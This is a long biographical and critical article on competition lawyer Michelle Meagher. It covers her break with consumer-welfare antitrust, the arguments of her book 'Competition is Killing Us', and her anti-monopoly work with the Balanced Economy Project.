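# Michelle Meagher: competition lawyer, author and co-founder of the Balanced Economy Project

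## Training, legal practice and the break with free-market thinking

Michelle Meagher is a British competition lawyer, author and campaigner. She wrote *Competition is Killing Us* (2020), about corporate power, which Martin Wolf of the Financial Times picked as one of the year's best economics books. She also co-founded the Balanced Economy Project, which campaigns against monopoly. Interviewers and fellow reformers tend to come to her for an insider's view of the system meant to keep markets competitive. Before she became a critic of that system, she worked both for regulators and for law firms that help companies get mergers approved.

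Meagher studied philosophy, politics and economics at Oxford and then took an LL.M., a master's degree in law, at Georgetown University in Washington. There she studied antitrust, the American name for competition law, which covers cartels, mergers and abuse of a dominant market position. According to Competition Policy International's biography, *Michelle Meagher*, she has practised at Linklaters and Allen & Overy, two leading London law firms. She has also worked for the Office of Fair Trading, which reviewed mergers in Britain until 2014, and for the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law in the United States. The biography also lists the International Finance Corporation, the arm of the World Bank Group that invests in private business in developing countries, and research for the American Antitrust Institute and the Institute of Economic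 Affairs in Kenya.

The biography gives no dates for any of these posts. In *In Conversation with Michelle Meagher*, an interview with Michael Kades, then head of competition policy at the American research organisation Equitable Growth, Meagher put private practice first and the regulators and the World Bank later. Her quick spoken summary does not show which posts she held before she changed her mind about competition and which after. Accounts also differ on how long she practised. A speaker biography from the University of Haifa gives "several years", while the economist Howard Smith, in Five Books' *Books by Michelle Meagher*, said "some decades". The Haifa biography is more likely to be right, because Smith was describing her book in conversation.

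### What a competition lawyer does in a merger

A large part of the work is merger control, in which a regulator reviews deals that combine companies and can block them or attach conditions. The merging companies' lawyers have to persuade the regulator that the deal will not create or increase market power, the ability of a company to set prices or terms without losing its business to rivals.

They begin by arguing about what the market is. Regulators imagine a single company that sells all the cola in a country, and ask whether it could profitably raise the price by a small amount, commonly 5%. If the rise would lose money because too many drinkers would switch to lemonade, lemonade belongs in the market too, and the regulators repeat the test on the wider group. Two companies that together sell half of all cola may sell only a tenth of all cold drinks, so the merging companies usually press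 for a wide market and rivals who oppose the deal press for a narrow one.

Then they measure market shares, usually summarized by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squares of the companies' percentage shares. Suppose five companies have 20% each. The index is 5 × 20² = 2,000. If two of them merge, one company has 40% and three have 20%, and the index rises to 40² + 3 × 20² = 2,800. A market with a single seller scores 10,000, and one with hundreds of tiny sellers scores close to zero. Because the shares are squared, a merger between large companies raises the index much more than one between small companies. The merger in the example adds 800 points, while a merger of two companies with 2% each would add 8.

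Under the guidelines that the American agencies used in 2013, a market above 2,500 counted as highly concentrated, and the agencies presumed that a merger which added more than 200 points and ended above that line would probably increase market power. (They lowered the two figures to 1,800 and 100 in 2023.) The invented merger would therefore start with a presumption against it. The lawyers could try to rebut this by showing that new competitors could easily enter, that the two companies' products are not close substitutes, or that the merger will cut costs and customers will get some of the savings. Economists on each side estimate what will happen to prices, and the outcome often depends on whom the regulator believes.

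### The case for judging by price

Price became central largely because of the Chicago School, the economists and lawyers who made consumer welfare the aim of US antitrust from the 1970s on. Under the consumer welfare standard, courts and regulators judge business conduct by its effect on consumers, which in practice mostly means its effect on price and output.

The Chicago lawyers had a valid complaint about how American courts had decided earlier competition cases. The courts had pursued several often conflicting aims at once, including low prices, the survival of small shops and the dispersal of economic power. In 1966 the Supreme Court ruled against a merger of two Los Angeles grocery chains with about 7.5% of the city's grocery sales between them. A dissenting judge wrote that the only consistency he could find in such cases was that the government always won. Robert Bork, the school's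 best-known lawyer, argued in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978) that judges who have several aims, and no way of weighing them against each other, can decide more or less as they please.

A single aim was meant to end that. Economists can measure prices and output, at least roughly, so two judges with the same evidence should reach the same result, and a company can work out beforehand what it may do. Bork also held that companies often grow large because they are efficient, so a law against size as such may protect weak competitors at the expense of customers. A person can accept all of this and still care about pollution or low wages, which the Chicago school would leave to taxes and other laws.

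### How Meagher changed her mind

Meagher told Equitable Growth that she had been a teenage Thatcherite, an admirer of Margaret Thatcher's free-market politics, and had believed that competitive markets should be spread across the world. Competition law appealed to her because it combined law with economics and because she saw it as one of the main tools for structuring an economy. Someone with those beliefs would naturally see merger work as a way to benefit everyone by keeping markets competitive.

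Meagher dates the break to 2013, when she says she realised that unrestricted competition is not always good. She also came to see the regulatory system as failing by its own measure, because markets were becoming more concentrated despite its many lawyers, economists, advisers and lobbyists. Kades recalled from Meagher's book that the moment came while she was calculating market shares or HHI figures.

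The second realisation is a factual claim, and she has acknowledged a gap in the evidence for it. In the same interview she pointed to rising concentration and rising mark-ups (the difference between a product's price and what it costs to make) around the world. But when Kades asked what research she would most like to see, she named evidence of concentration in Europe and elsewhere outside the United States, where she understood the data to be poorer. Her case that competition law had failed was therefore stronger for the United States than for the country where she mostly worked.

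Meagher's first realisation followed the collapse of Rana Plaza, an eight-storey building in greater Dhaka, Bangladesh, on 24 April 2013, with garment workers inside. Cracks had appeared the day before, and managers had ordered people back to work. More than 1,000 people died and 2,500 were injured, according to *The true cost of cheap labour in the Bangladeshi textiles industry* (Shackle, 2015). Meagher opens her book with the collapse. According to ProMarket, an online magazine about competition and regulation, she was working on a merger between two soda companies at the time, and she came to see the workers in Bangladesh and the merging companies as opposite ends of one system that depends on cheap labour.

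The link is loose, since soft drinks companies do not make shirts and no merger decision caused the building to collapse. But Rana Plaza gave Meagher a horrifying example of an externality, a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people outside the transaction. The shopper gets a cheap shirt, the brand makes a sale, and the workers at the sewing machines bear the danger of the building. An economist might object to the term, since the workers have a contract with the factory and so are party to one of the transactions involved. Meagher tends to speak of externalised costs and exploitation together, and the label makes little difference to her argument that a price can be low because somebody else is bearing part of the cost.

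She also drew a lesson about how lawyers define markets. She told Equitable Growth that the textbook monopoly case concerns a single seller in a domestic market that uses its power against consumers. In a global supply chain, the consumers may live in Europe and the producers in Bangladesh or West Africa, while powerful companies between them control how much of the value each group gets. A regulator who looked only at the European end would see cheap clothes and no problem. Islam and Kerr (2026), in *Rana Plaza 13 Years On*, report that structural problems persist in the industry despite large investments in factory safety since the collapse. That fits her view that the problems go beyond unsafe buildings, but it does not show that concentrated market power is the cause.

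Meagher described the drinks merger in a 2020 interview with the British think tank Common Wealth, *Michelle Meagher on competition and the firm*. She was working at four in the morning to get a billion-pound deal approved. In theory, she and the other lawyers were there to make sure fizzy drinks would be as cheap as possible. It struck her that this did nobody any good. The health costs of the drinks, nutrition, food culture and the conditions of production were all irrelevant to the case. She also thought about the money going to lawyers, economists and regulators to study this one market, when there were concentrations throughout the rest of the food supply chain.

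She concluded that many goods are too cheap, because their prices leave out part of what it costs society to produce them. This is awkward for an opponent of monopoly, because if fizzy drinks are too cheap, a monopolist who raises the price and sells fewer of them might benefit the public. Meagher saw the difficulty and rejected the inference, arguing that a company that can raise prices like this is privately taxing citizens. The distinction is fair, since the proceeds of a public tax go to the public, while a monopoly's owners keep theirs. But if a public tax is better, the obvious Chicago reply is to tax the sugar, as Britain has done since 2018, and leave the competition authority to keep the drinks market competitive.

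Noah Phillips, then an FTC commissioner, made that reply in general terms. Equitable Growth's *Myths about competition in the global economy harm humanity and our planet* reports his view that better wages, less inequality and environmental protection are worthy goals but do not belong in competition policy. He held that antitrust protects competition, and that healthy competition does not always produce the best outcome for everyone a company affects.

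Meagher does not think the jobs can be separated so neatly, because a merger review can count a cost shifted onto others as a saving. A merged company may use its new size to pay its suppliers less and give its workers worse terms. Its costs then fall, its prices may fall too, and the merger looks efficient by the consumer welfare standard. Economists call this buying power monopsony, and she told Equitable Growth that it cannot be squashed into consumer welfare. She somewhat underrates the existing law here. In 2022 an American court stopped the publisher Penguin Random House from buying its rival Simon & Schuster because some authors would have earned less for their books, and it reached that decision using the usual methods of merger analysis. Her argument is stronger when the harm comes with lower prices for consumers, and when the people harmed are far outside the market that the lawyers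 have defined.

Meagher also objects to treating low prices as proof of competition. The Chicago School used price as a proxy for consumer welfare, which nobody can observe directly. In her view, lawyers then fell into circular reasoning, concluding that markets with low prices must be competitive because they assumed that only competition could keep prices low. On the podcast Pitchfork Economics, she gave the ride-hailing company Uber as an example where prices might be low for other reasons. Investors were subsidising the fares, and drivers went without paid sick leave and holidays, a cost that she said somebody else in society had to pay.

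How the two turning points relate in time is unclear. The Common Wealth interview gives no year for the drinks merger and does not mention Rana Plaza, whereas ProMarket dates both to 2013. The Majority Report's *3/15 Competition is Killing Us & How to Stop Big Business* (2021), the notes to a radio interview, describes an "existential awakening" at a multinational law firm. These are probably all accounts of one episode, but they do not establish whether the collapse made her see the merger differently or the merger had already unsettled her. She also said that earlier cases should probably have alarmed her more than they did, which suggests that her doubts built up gradually. In a tweet on the day the book came out, reproduced in Irish Tech News' *Why Competition is Killing Us, insights with Michelle Meagher*, she called the book the story of a "conversion away from free markets".

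She told Common Wealth that she still believed capitalism could benefit a broader range of people, and that after the drinks merger she went looking for companies that were doing some good. This led her to corporate governance, the rules on who controls a company and for whose benefit. As a competition lawyer she had never asked what went on inside a company. Lawyers in her field assumed that companies maximise profits for their shareholders, and asked only whether they competed fairly. She now thought that what companies were competing for mattered a great deal, and she began to treat competition law and company law as parts of one problem, first in the article "Powerless Antitrust" (2019) and then in a book.

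## The UCL fellowship and the argument of "Competition is Killing Us"

Meagher stopped practising competition law in 2013 and spent the next five years mostly among people who work on corporate governance, as she recalled in *A Systems Approach to Antitrust Reform* (Meagher, 2021). This draft essay is based on a talk she gave in November 2020 to the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), Britain's competition regulator. In 2018 her book proposal was shortlisted for the Bracken Bower Prize, which the Financial Times and the consultancy McKinsey give for a proposal by an author under 35. The prize was worth £15,000 that year. The shortlist had 12 proposals, according to Strathclyde Business School's *Business book proposal shortlisted for Bracken Bower Prize 2018* (2018).

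By November 2019 Meagher was a senior policy fellow at University College London's (UCL) Centre for Law, Economics and Society. She also co-founded the Inclusive Competition Forum, which Irish Tech News describes as a think tank for democratising corporate power and the enforcement of competition law. Bookpath's author note, *Meagher Michelle*, says she sits on a corporate governance committee at the Institute of Chartered Accountants in England and Wales. Penguin published *Competition is Killing Us* on 10 September 2020. London Review Bookshop's *Competition is Killing Us* lists an afterword by Simon Holmes, a member of the tribunal that hears appeals against the CMA's decisions. Later that month Meagher argued for tougher competition laws in the Guardian article *Monopoly power is running wild* (Meagher, 2020).

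### How power dropped out of competition law

Meagher made the historical part of her case in *Powerless Antitrust* (Meagher, 2019), which she wrote as a UCL fellow. The paper appeared in an issue of Competition Policy International's *Antitrust Chronicle* (2019) on the consumer welfare standard, alongside articles on why the standard works and how to enforce the law better within it. Meagher argued that American law had, in two steps, stopped dealing with corporate power.

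In the 19th century, US states controlled companies through their charters, the documents that brought them into existence. A charter might confine a company to one industry, restrict its ownership of other companies or fix the tolls on its canal. If the company broke the terms, the state could bring a *quo warranto* case (Latin for "by what authority") and ask a court to dissolve it. Ohio won such a case against the Standard Oil trust, which then reincorporated in New Jersey, where the law was more permissive. States that wanted registration fees and taxes loosened their rules to attract companies, and charters stopped being an effective control.

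Congress passed the Sherman Act, the first federal antitrust law, in 1890. When the Supreme Court broke up Standard Oil under the Act in 1911, it also settled that only unreasonable restraints of trade were illegal. The government now usually had to prove harmful conduct, and a company's power was no longer the main concern. Between the 1950s and the 1970s, lawyers and judges shifted their focus again, from conduct to outcomes, meaning efficiency and prices.

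Meagher concluded that antitrust was meant to catch the corporate power that tax, labour and securities law had missed, and that it should do so again. Her account of what happened to charters is persuasive, although Standard Oil's escape also shows how poorly charters worked against the largest companies. Her claim about antitrust's purpose is less secure, because she infers it partly from reformers' debates over a federal charter law in the same years, and Bork read the history of the Sherman Act as showing a concern for consumers.

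### Too little competition and too much

Equitable Growth lists six beliefs that the book disputes. Three are about markets: that free markets are competitive, that corporate power is benign, and that antitrust law already controls it. The other three are about companies: that they compete to meet society's needs, that the law obliges them to maximise shareholders' returns, and that everyone gains from this because everyone is a shareholder. Meagher connects the two groups by arguing that many markets have too little competition to threaten the biggest companies, yet companies in those markets compete by pushing costs onto other people.

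As evidence that competition is lacking, Meagher told Pitchfork Economics' *Author interview* that 75% of American industries were more concentrated than 25 years before. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because an industry in the statistics is rarely a market in the legal sense. Hospitals in Boston and Dallas belong to one industry but do not compete for patients. In her CMA talk she gave better evidence, citing studies of completed mergers that found prices rose afterwards even in moderately concentrated industries. Those studies measure actual prices, though economists tend to pick mergers that looked doubtful from the start.

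One of Meagher's examples of excessive competition is the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which killed 11 people and spilled 4.9 million barrels of oil. Investigators found that BP had used unsafe practices after the project ran late and over budget. But a company with no rivals would also want to save money on a late project, so the example shows a motive for cutting corners without showing that competition created it.

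Meagher blames shareholder primacy, the doctrine that a company should be run first for its shareholders' financial benefit, for both corporate market power and the costs that companies impose on others. A company run this way has a reason to seek market power, because rivals reduce its profits. It also has a reason to leave its costs with workers, taxpayers or the climate whenever it can.

She adds that the law does not require any of this. She correctly notes that section 172 of Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires directors to consider employees, suppliers, the community and the environment, but they must do so while promoting the company's success for the benefit of its members, who are normally its shareholders. Her account of the other pressures on directors is more convincing. Companies pay executives in shares, large investors expect returns, and a low share price may attract a takeover.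 She also questioned the idea that everyone gains through a pension, telling Common Wealth that pension wealth follows lifetime income, so most of the gain goes to people who were already well off.

Meagher expects shareholders to get the savings that companies promise in merger cases, especially if the merger has removed a rival. She somewhat overstates this. In the simplest textbook model, a monopolist whose cost per item falls by £1 cuts its price by 50p, because it gains from selling more. However, a saving on head-office rent gives it no reason to cut the price.

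An invented example, which is not Meagher's, shows how a price test can miss harm to workers. A factory makes 100,000 shirts a year and saves £0.40 on each by cutting safety. Other factories do the same, and the price of a shirt falls by £0.40. The cuts also create a 1% chance each year of an accident that would do £7 million of harm to the factory's workers. That is an expected harm of £70,000 a year, or £0.70 a shirt. A regulator who looks only at the price records a gain of £0.40 a shirt, but society loses £0.30 a shirt once the expected harm is included.

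Competition can kill in the sense that a factory that keeps its fire doors has to charge £0.40 more and may lose its orders. But a monopolist would also be tempted to save the £0.40, and would keep more of it, so less competition would not make the workers safer.

Meagher's solution is to make power the target of the law. She told the CMA that too little competition is really too much power in the hands of a few companies, and that what looks like too much competition is their ability to exclude rivals and exploit people who depend on them. This fits a big clothing brand that squeezes its suppliers, but not a thousand small farms that pollute the same river, because none of them has power over anybody. She sometimes avoids the problem by treating a company's ability to shift its costs onto others as a kind of power, and in *Powerless Antitrust* she suggested using externalities as an indicator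 of power. The farms would then count as powerful because they pollute, and calling a company powerful would no longer help a regulator decide which companies to restrain.

### Dispersing, democratising and dissolving power

On Pitchfork Economics, Meagher grouped her remedies under three headings (dispersing, democratising and dissolving power) and said she should have used those headings in the book.

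Meagher argues that power can be dispersed largely under existing law. She wants regulators to approve fewer mergers, doubt promised savings, challenge more abuses and break up companies where size itself causes the harm. This is more moderate than Penguin's description of *Competition is Killing Us*, which says that no government has the power to regulate these companies. In the CMA talk she also proposed making companies prove, after a merger, that consumers had received the promised benefits, or risk having the deal undone. By then the merged company may have closed offices and combined its computer systems, so the threat would probably be more useful for deterring harmful mergers than for reversing them.

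Meagher would democratise power through stakeholder governance, which gives workers, suppliers, communities or others affected by a company a say in how it is run. Competition authorities can already make a company sell a division, and she would also let them impose stakeholder governance on companies they find to be powerful. For example, musicians might sit on the board of Spotify and drivers on the board of Uber. She would also change directors' legal duties, but only if the people protected by the new duties could enforce them in court.

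The other part of democratising power is to let weak parties act together. Meagher calls a company a "cartel of capital" because the people inside it are free to coordinate. A delivery company can set the pay of thousands of riders at once. But if the riders are independent businesses, as the High Court had accepted in the case of Deliveroo, they may break the law by agreeing on a minimum fee. Some of what she wanted has since happened in the European Union, where the Commission announced in 2022 that competition law would not block collective agreements by self-employed people whose position is similar to that of employees.

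She is much less willing to let large companies cooperate. Some reformers would allow them to make agreements that competition law normally forbids if the purpose is to protect the environment or pay farmers a living wage. Meagher told the CMA that this could strengthen the companies that had exploited the farmers, and that giving the farmers more power would be better.

Her last remedy is to dissolve companies that repeatedly act against the public interest. British courts can already wind up a company on this ground, but the authorities mostly use the power against small financial scams. Meagher suggested that oil companies might have owned up to climate change decades earlier if their directors had feared dissolution. But a government would hesitate to close a company with 100,000 employees, and its directors would know that. When the podcast's host suggested replacing the board and leaving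 the shareholders in place, as in a bankruptcy, she agreed that it could work like that.

### Facebook, data and voluntary codes

Facebook bought Instagram in 2012. Meagher told Common Wealth that regulators had thought the two did not compete, because Instagram was for sharing photos and Facebook had no camera function. In her account, Facebook and its investors saw Instagram as a company that might take Facebook's users, or as a way into a new market. She wanted regulators to look at such deals as venture capitalists do. A large company that buys a young rival may shut it down, or may absorb its technology and give users the product without the competition that might have improved it.

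On Pitchfork Economics she said that people unhappy with Facebook had few other places to go, unless they were teenagers with some new app. She agreed when the host replied that Facebook would eventually buy the app. Facebook did not buy TikTok, however, and competition from TikTok was a large part of the reason an American judge ruled in November 2025 that the FTC had failed to prove that Meta, Facebook's parent company, still had a monopoly. The ruling counts against her confidence that the largest companies could always buy their challengers, but it does not show that the regulators were right in 2012, because it dealt with the market as it stood in 2025.

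Meagher also claimed that Google and Facebook's hold on online advertising was like a tax of £500 on every British household. The figure comes from the CMA, which divided all British spending on digital advertising, about £14 billion in 2019, by the number of households. Companies would still advertise in a competitive market, so monopoly can account for only part of the £500.

Her remedies for these companies are based on how they grow. A network becomes more useful as more people join, and a company with more users collects more data, which it can use to improve the service and attract still more users. In the CMA talk Meagher supported data pools, which let several companies draw on the same data, and interoperability, which lets people on one service deal with people on another. She preferred such measures, which slow the growth of power, to pursuing companies once they are dominant.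 Data pools also give more companies access to personal information, a drawback she did not mention in the talk.

In 2020 the British government was planning a regulator for digital markets, which Meagher understood would rely largely on voluntary codes of conduct. She told Common Wealth that such codes would never change a business model built on data, because the companies would only do what they had to. In 2024 Parliament gave the Competition and Markets Authority power to impose binding conduct requirements on the most powerful digital companies and to fine those that disobey.

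Her boldest suggestion to the CMA was to slow the market down. If technology changes faster than regulators can bring cases, she said, regulators might allow plainly beneficial innovations and delay or temporarily block unproven ones. She admitted that this bordered on heresy. Few innovations are proven before anyone has used them, and she did not explain how a regulator would count the benefits people lose while they wait.

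### Objections to the argument

Many economists would say competition law is the wrong tool. In the shirt example, a law that made the factory pay for injuries would solve the problem, because the owner would spend £0.40 to avoid a bill of £0.70. Safety inspectors could also solve it. Such laws also reach small factories that no competition authority would investigate.

Meagher replies that powerful companies weaken or evade the laws meant to restrain them. In *Powerless Antitrust* she compared relying on regulation alone to feeding a beast while trusting the strength of its cage. She told the CMA that antitrust and regulation depend on each other, because no regulator can control a company bigger than the state. This is a good argument for limiting the power of very large companies, but a much weaker one for having the people who review mergers also judge fire safety. Governments can also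 deal with foreign suppliers more directly, as France did in 2017 when it made its largest companies answer for serious dangers in their supply chains.

Bork's complaint about judges with several aims also applies to Meagher's proposals. Suppose a merger of two bakeries would make bread 1% cheaper, eliminate 200 jobs and reduce pollution from deliveries. No formula converts these effects into a common unit, so two honest officials could disagree about whether to approve the merger.

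Meagher answered that the present system is already political, because regulators hear mostly from big business and many of the people affected have no right to take part in a case. In her view, lawyers have gained predictability but lost effectiveness. She would keep efficiency as evidence of whether a merger serves the public interest, and have elected legislators decide what the public interest is. She conceded that the public interest may be harder to measure than efficiency. Her answer shows that the present rules are not neutral, but the official with the bakery case still has to choose. Simple rules would help the official more, and she supports some, such as presumptions that put the burden of proof on the companies. These rules can be predictable without resting on price alone.

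Meagher had called a monopolist's high prices for soft drinks a private tax, in reply to the objection that high prices could reduce harmful consumption. Another answer, which she did not give in the Common Wealth interview, is that a monopolist chooses the most profitable price, regardless of the size of the harm. In the shirt example, it would sell fewer shirts, but each would still come from a factory without fire doors.

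Meagher herself raised the hardest case for stakeholder governance. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that cheated emissions tests. Under German law, employees fill half the seats on the company's supervisory board. Meagher told Common Wealth that their presence had made no difference, whether or not the board knew about the cheating. Banks and the local community were also represented, but no environmental group was. Employees want their company to sell cars, and the people who breathed the fumes were outside the company.

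The same thing could happen with the shirts, because employee seats at a British clothing chain would go to its British staff, while the sewing workers in Bangladesh work for a separate supplier. Meagher wants a wider range of people to see what a company knows and have the power to act on it. She admitted that there was no utopian answer and the results would always be messy. Somebody would still have to decide which outsiders get a seat, and directors who answer to many groups can play one off against another.

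### Reception

Friso Bostoen, a competition law scholar at Tilburg University, reviewed the book in Lexxion's *The antitrust books you should've read in 2020 [part 1]*. He liked that it combined two usually separate debates, about monopoly and shareholder value. Meagher calls her solution "stakeholder antitrust", and Bostoen especially praised a chapter of changes to the current system that regulators could act on. He also thought she dealt thoughtfully with the objections about multiple values and about leaving externalities to other laws, although he did not consider them settled.

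The Oxford economist Howard Smith recommended the book as one of five in *The best books on Antitrust*, an interview with King. He called it "very polemical" and contrasted it with *The Antitrust Paradigm* by Jonathan Baker, who believes in the existing system and wants to make it more effective. Smith noted that some economists had begun to argue that competition policy should address inequality and sustainability, but said that Meagher went a little further than most. He also said that she wanted boards built on something like the German model, which fits poorly with what she had said about Volkswagen.

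Meagher told the CMA that many competition specialists sympathised with her criticism and even some of her solutions, but strongly resisted the book's title and central claim. Most reformers on her side wanted more competition. She partly blamed the word "competition", which people use in so many senses that her editor once asked whether she could write the book without it. By early 2021 she preferred "antitrust", "antimonopoly" or, for clarity, "excessive power".

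## The Balanced Economy Project and the case for limiting corporations

After writing the book, Meagher wondered why Europe had no equivalent of the anti-monopoly movement in the United States. People often call the American reformers Neo-Brandeisians, after Louis Brandeis, a Supreme Court judge who distrusted big business. They treat concentrated private power as a harm in itself. In early 2021, President Biden began giving Neo-Brandeisians senior posts in government, and he soon chose one of them, the legal scholar Lina Khan, to lead the FTC.

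In late 2020 Barry Lynn, an American journalist and a leading figure in that movement, sent Meagher an article by Nicholas Shaxson called "If tax havens scare you, monopolies should too. And vice versa." Shaxson had written a bestselling book about tax havens and now wanted an anti-monopoly movement outside the United States. He and Meagher began working together almost immediately, according to the first issue of the Balanced Economy Project's newsletter, *The Counterbalance*. The third founder, John Christensen, was a former economic adviser to the government of Jersey who had led the creation of the Tax Justice Network in 2003 to campaign against tax havens. The newsletter started in March 2021, according to the Tax Justice Network's *A new anti monopoly initiative opens today* (2021), and the founders registered the project as a company that May.

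Meagher told Equitable Growth that tax campaigners had spent 15 years explaining a complex area of law to a wide public and getting it changed, and that she hoped to do the same. She knew competition law as a practitioner, and Shaxson knew finance and how capital moves between countries. The two subjects also share a mechanism, in which a government that cuts taxes or weakens its company law can attract business from its neighbours, who then feel pressure to do the same. American states had done this with corporate charters in the 19th century.

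### What the project set out to do

One of the project's aims was to adapt the American critique for other countries. Meagher said many poorer countries had copied their competition laws from the United States and the European Union in the early 2000s. Some of these laws mention efficiency or consumer welfare, although America's Sherman Act does not. American and European authorities also effectively decide the largest global mergers, such as the German company Bayer's purchase of the seed producer Monsanto, which affected farmers elsewhere.

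The founders rejected the view, which they attributed to the economist Thomas Philippon, that monopoly is mainly an American problem. They pointed out that the European Commission approved Google's purchase of the fitness-tracker maker Fitbit in December 2020, while American states were suing Google and Facebook. But one merger is weak evidence, and the Commission had by then fined Google more than €8 billion in three cases. Meagher was also asking for better data on market concentration in Europe, so the founders were more confident than the evidence allowed.

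The project also wanted to help charities, unions and campaign groups use competition law. Meagher and her colleagues had talked to dozens of organisations that dealt with corporate power in separate fields but did not see competition law as a tool they could use. For example, a regulator can do little with a farmers' union's complaint that a merger of two dairies is unfair, but it has a reason to investigate if the union shows that its members would have only one buyer left for their milk. The drawback is that campaigners who argue in the regulator's language also accept, at least for that case, the legal tests that Meagher wants to replace.

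Finally, the project wanted regulators to listen to more than companies and their advisers. Meagher thought corporate lobbying had shaped competition law for decades partly because so few people lobbied on the other side. She wanted to build something at least as powerful as the corporate lobby, a very ambitious aim for a small charity-funded group. According to Endole's *Balanced Economy Project*, the group had two employees in the year to May 2025 and ended that year with £569,000 in the bank. The project's *About us* states that it takes money from individuals and public-interest grant-makers and refuses it from companies and political parties.

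*The Counterbalance*, the Balanced Economy Project's newsletter, presents the project's arguments to a general audience. One issue, *Stakeholder capitalism's blind spot*, introduced a report that the project had published with the researcher Denise Hearn and the American Economic Liberties Project. Hearn complained that investors who press companies about their social obligations had been silent about concentrated corporate power. The newsletter's writers use "monopoly" for any company with excessive market power, including one with many competitors. This is easier to read than technical terms such as "oligopsony", but a court would still need to know how much market power is excessive.

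### The 2024 report on breakups

*Breaking Up the Giants of Harm* (Shaxson and Godfrey, 2024) makes the project's case for splitting up dominant companies. Claire Godfrey is the project's executive director. She and Shaxson thanked Meagher and several others for their help with the report.

Shaxson and Godfrey argue that it is easier to separate a company once than to police it for ever. Amazon runs a marketplace and also sells its own products there, so it has a reason to favour them. A regulator can forbid this, but must then keep checking how Amazon ranks products, and Amazon will always know more about that than the regulator. If a different company owned the retail business, the motive would disappear. They apply the same reasoning to the four largest accounting firms, which audit companies and also sell them consultancy.

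Two cases show that breakups can work. Shaxson and Godfrey cite them in answer to opponents, who often compare a breakup to unscrambling eggs. The American telephone company AT&T took two years to divide a million employees and 24,000 buildings among itself and seven regional companies. After the British airport operator BAA had to sell Gatwick, Stansted and Edinburgh, evaluations found lower costs and better service. But parts of both AT&T and Standard Oil later merged again, so the benefits of a breakup depend on strict merger control afterwards.

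Shaxson and Godfrey's evidence that merger control has been lax is weaker. They note that the European Commission blocked only 14 of the 6,462 mergers notified to it between 2005 and 2023. But many of those mergers were harmless, and companies often abandon a doubtful deal or agree to sell part of the business before the Commission can block it. Shaxson and Godfrey accept that aircraft manufacturers need to be large and that nobody should build four railway networks side by side.

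### Meagher's role since the founding

The Balanced Economy Project called Meagher its co-director in an early post, *The Balanced Economy*. She stopped being a director of the company on 3 October 2024, according to Endole. Shaxson had left the board that May, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for BALANCED ECONOMY PROJECT*. In December 2026 the project's site listed Meagher only as "Co-founder", with no staff or board position. Christensen was still on the board, and Shaxson was not listed. Meagher therefore no longer has any formal role in running the project and probably no longer works there, although she may still help informally.

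After co-founding the project, Meagher became a senior fellow at SOMO, the Centre for Research on Multinational Corporations in Amsterdam. According to SOMO, she works on monopoly and corporate governance, and researches the systemic sources of corporate power and where to intervene. SOMO's executive director, Audrey Gaughran, chairs the project's board. ProMarket's biography of Meagher lists both the fellowship and her position at UCL.

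### Monopoly power and climate change

Meagher's most detailed legal proposals since the book are about the environment. In 2023 she and Holmes, who had written the book's afterword, published *A sustainable future*, a three-part article in the *European Competition Law Review*. They asked whether controlling monopoly power could help to limit climate change, and argued that powerful companies can lobby against climate rules and impose environmentally damaging terms on communities and suppliers.

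They admitted that researchers had barely explored this link, but cited an estimate that 100 companies had been responsible for more than 70% of industrial greenhouse gas emissions since 1988. That estimate includes emissions from customers burning the companies' fuel, and the 100 include state-owned producers such as Saudi Aramco. Splitting an oil company in two would not by itself reduce the amount of oil people burn.

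Holmes and Meagher object that competition law based on consumer welfare encourages companies to produce as much as possible, when the world needs to use fewer resources. But curbing monopolies might increase resource use, because monopolists usually produce less than competitive companies do to keep prices high. Holmes and Meagher's point about lobbying is stronger, because a few large companies can agree on a political campaign and pay for it more easily than a hundred small ones.

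They described competition law as both a sword and a shield. As a sword, it would let regulators treat some environmentally harmful practices as abuses of a dominant position. As a shield, it would protect a dominant supplier that refused to sell to a customer who would not recycle the product. A supplier might use this protection as an excuse to cut off a rival, so a regulator would have to check whether the environmental reason was genuine.

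They suggested that merging companies, or perhaps only large ones, might have to prove that their deal would not harm the climate. They also supported a proposal by the economists Tommaso Valletti and Hans Zenger to weigh the size of a possible harm as well as its likelihood. At present, the European Commission must show that harm is more likely than not to block a merger. It would therefore have to approve a merger with a 40% chance of doing €1 billion of harm and a 60% chance of bringing €100 million of benefits. But the expected harm is €400 million and the expected benefit is only €60 million, so a regulator who weighed both size and likelihood would block it. The argument is persuasive and does not depend on climate change, though regulators can rarely estimate such figures with much confidence.

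### Limits on what a corporation may be

Khan and Jonathan Kanter, who had run the Justice Department's antitrust division, left office after Donald Trump won the 2024 election. Some antitrust specialists declared the Neo-Brandeisian movement over. In a March 2025 ProMarket essay, Meagher called the movement a "rightful correction" and urged it to develop and preserve its ideas.

Meagher distinguished between intrinsic and extrinsic limits on corporations. Intrinsic limits restrict what a corporation may be, including its size, lifespan and range of activities, while extrinsic limits restrict what it may do. A law that ended every company after 20 years would be an intrinsic limit, and a ban on dumping waste in rivers is an extrinsic one.

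American states once relied much more on intrinsic limits, such as charters that confined a company to one industry. Pennsylvania's first general law on forming companies limited their life to 20 years, and Ohio's limited it to 40. Such laws also limited how much capital a company could raise and how much it could borrow. Meagher likes these limits because they worked more or less automatically, without a regulator having to prove that a company had harmed anyone.

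Meagher believes extrinsic limits have largely stopped working for the biggest companies, which can treat fines as a cost of doing business. She cited a report that Big Tech could pay off all its 2024 fines in under three weeks. If a company makes £1 billion by breaking the law and has a 50% chance of being caught and fined £1.5 billion, the expected fine is £750 million, which leaves an expected profit of £250 million.

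But a larger fine would fix the problem in this example. If it were £2.5 billion, the expected cost would be £1.25 billion and the company would do better to obey. In *Harnessing Economic Competition for a Sustainable Europe*, published in July 2024 as part of a Green European Journal series they curated, Meagher and the writer Edouard Gaudot had noted that the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. They said this was one reason companies pay attention to competition law. The low fines in her later essay are therefore a better argument for using existing powers than for limiting corporations' size. Her stronger point is that cases drag on in the courts for years while the company keeps its power.

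Meagher also supports bright-line rules, which forbid something outright so that nobody has to argue over its effects in each case. Her examples include a proposal by the lawyers Robert Lande and Sandeep Vaheesan to ban all big mergers. Another proposal, from the law professor Zephyr Teachout, would take limited liability away from companies above a certain size. Shareholders would then risk more than they had invested, which would give them a reason to keep companies small.

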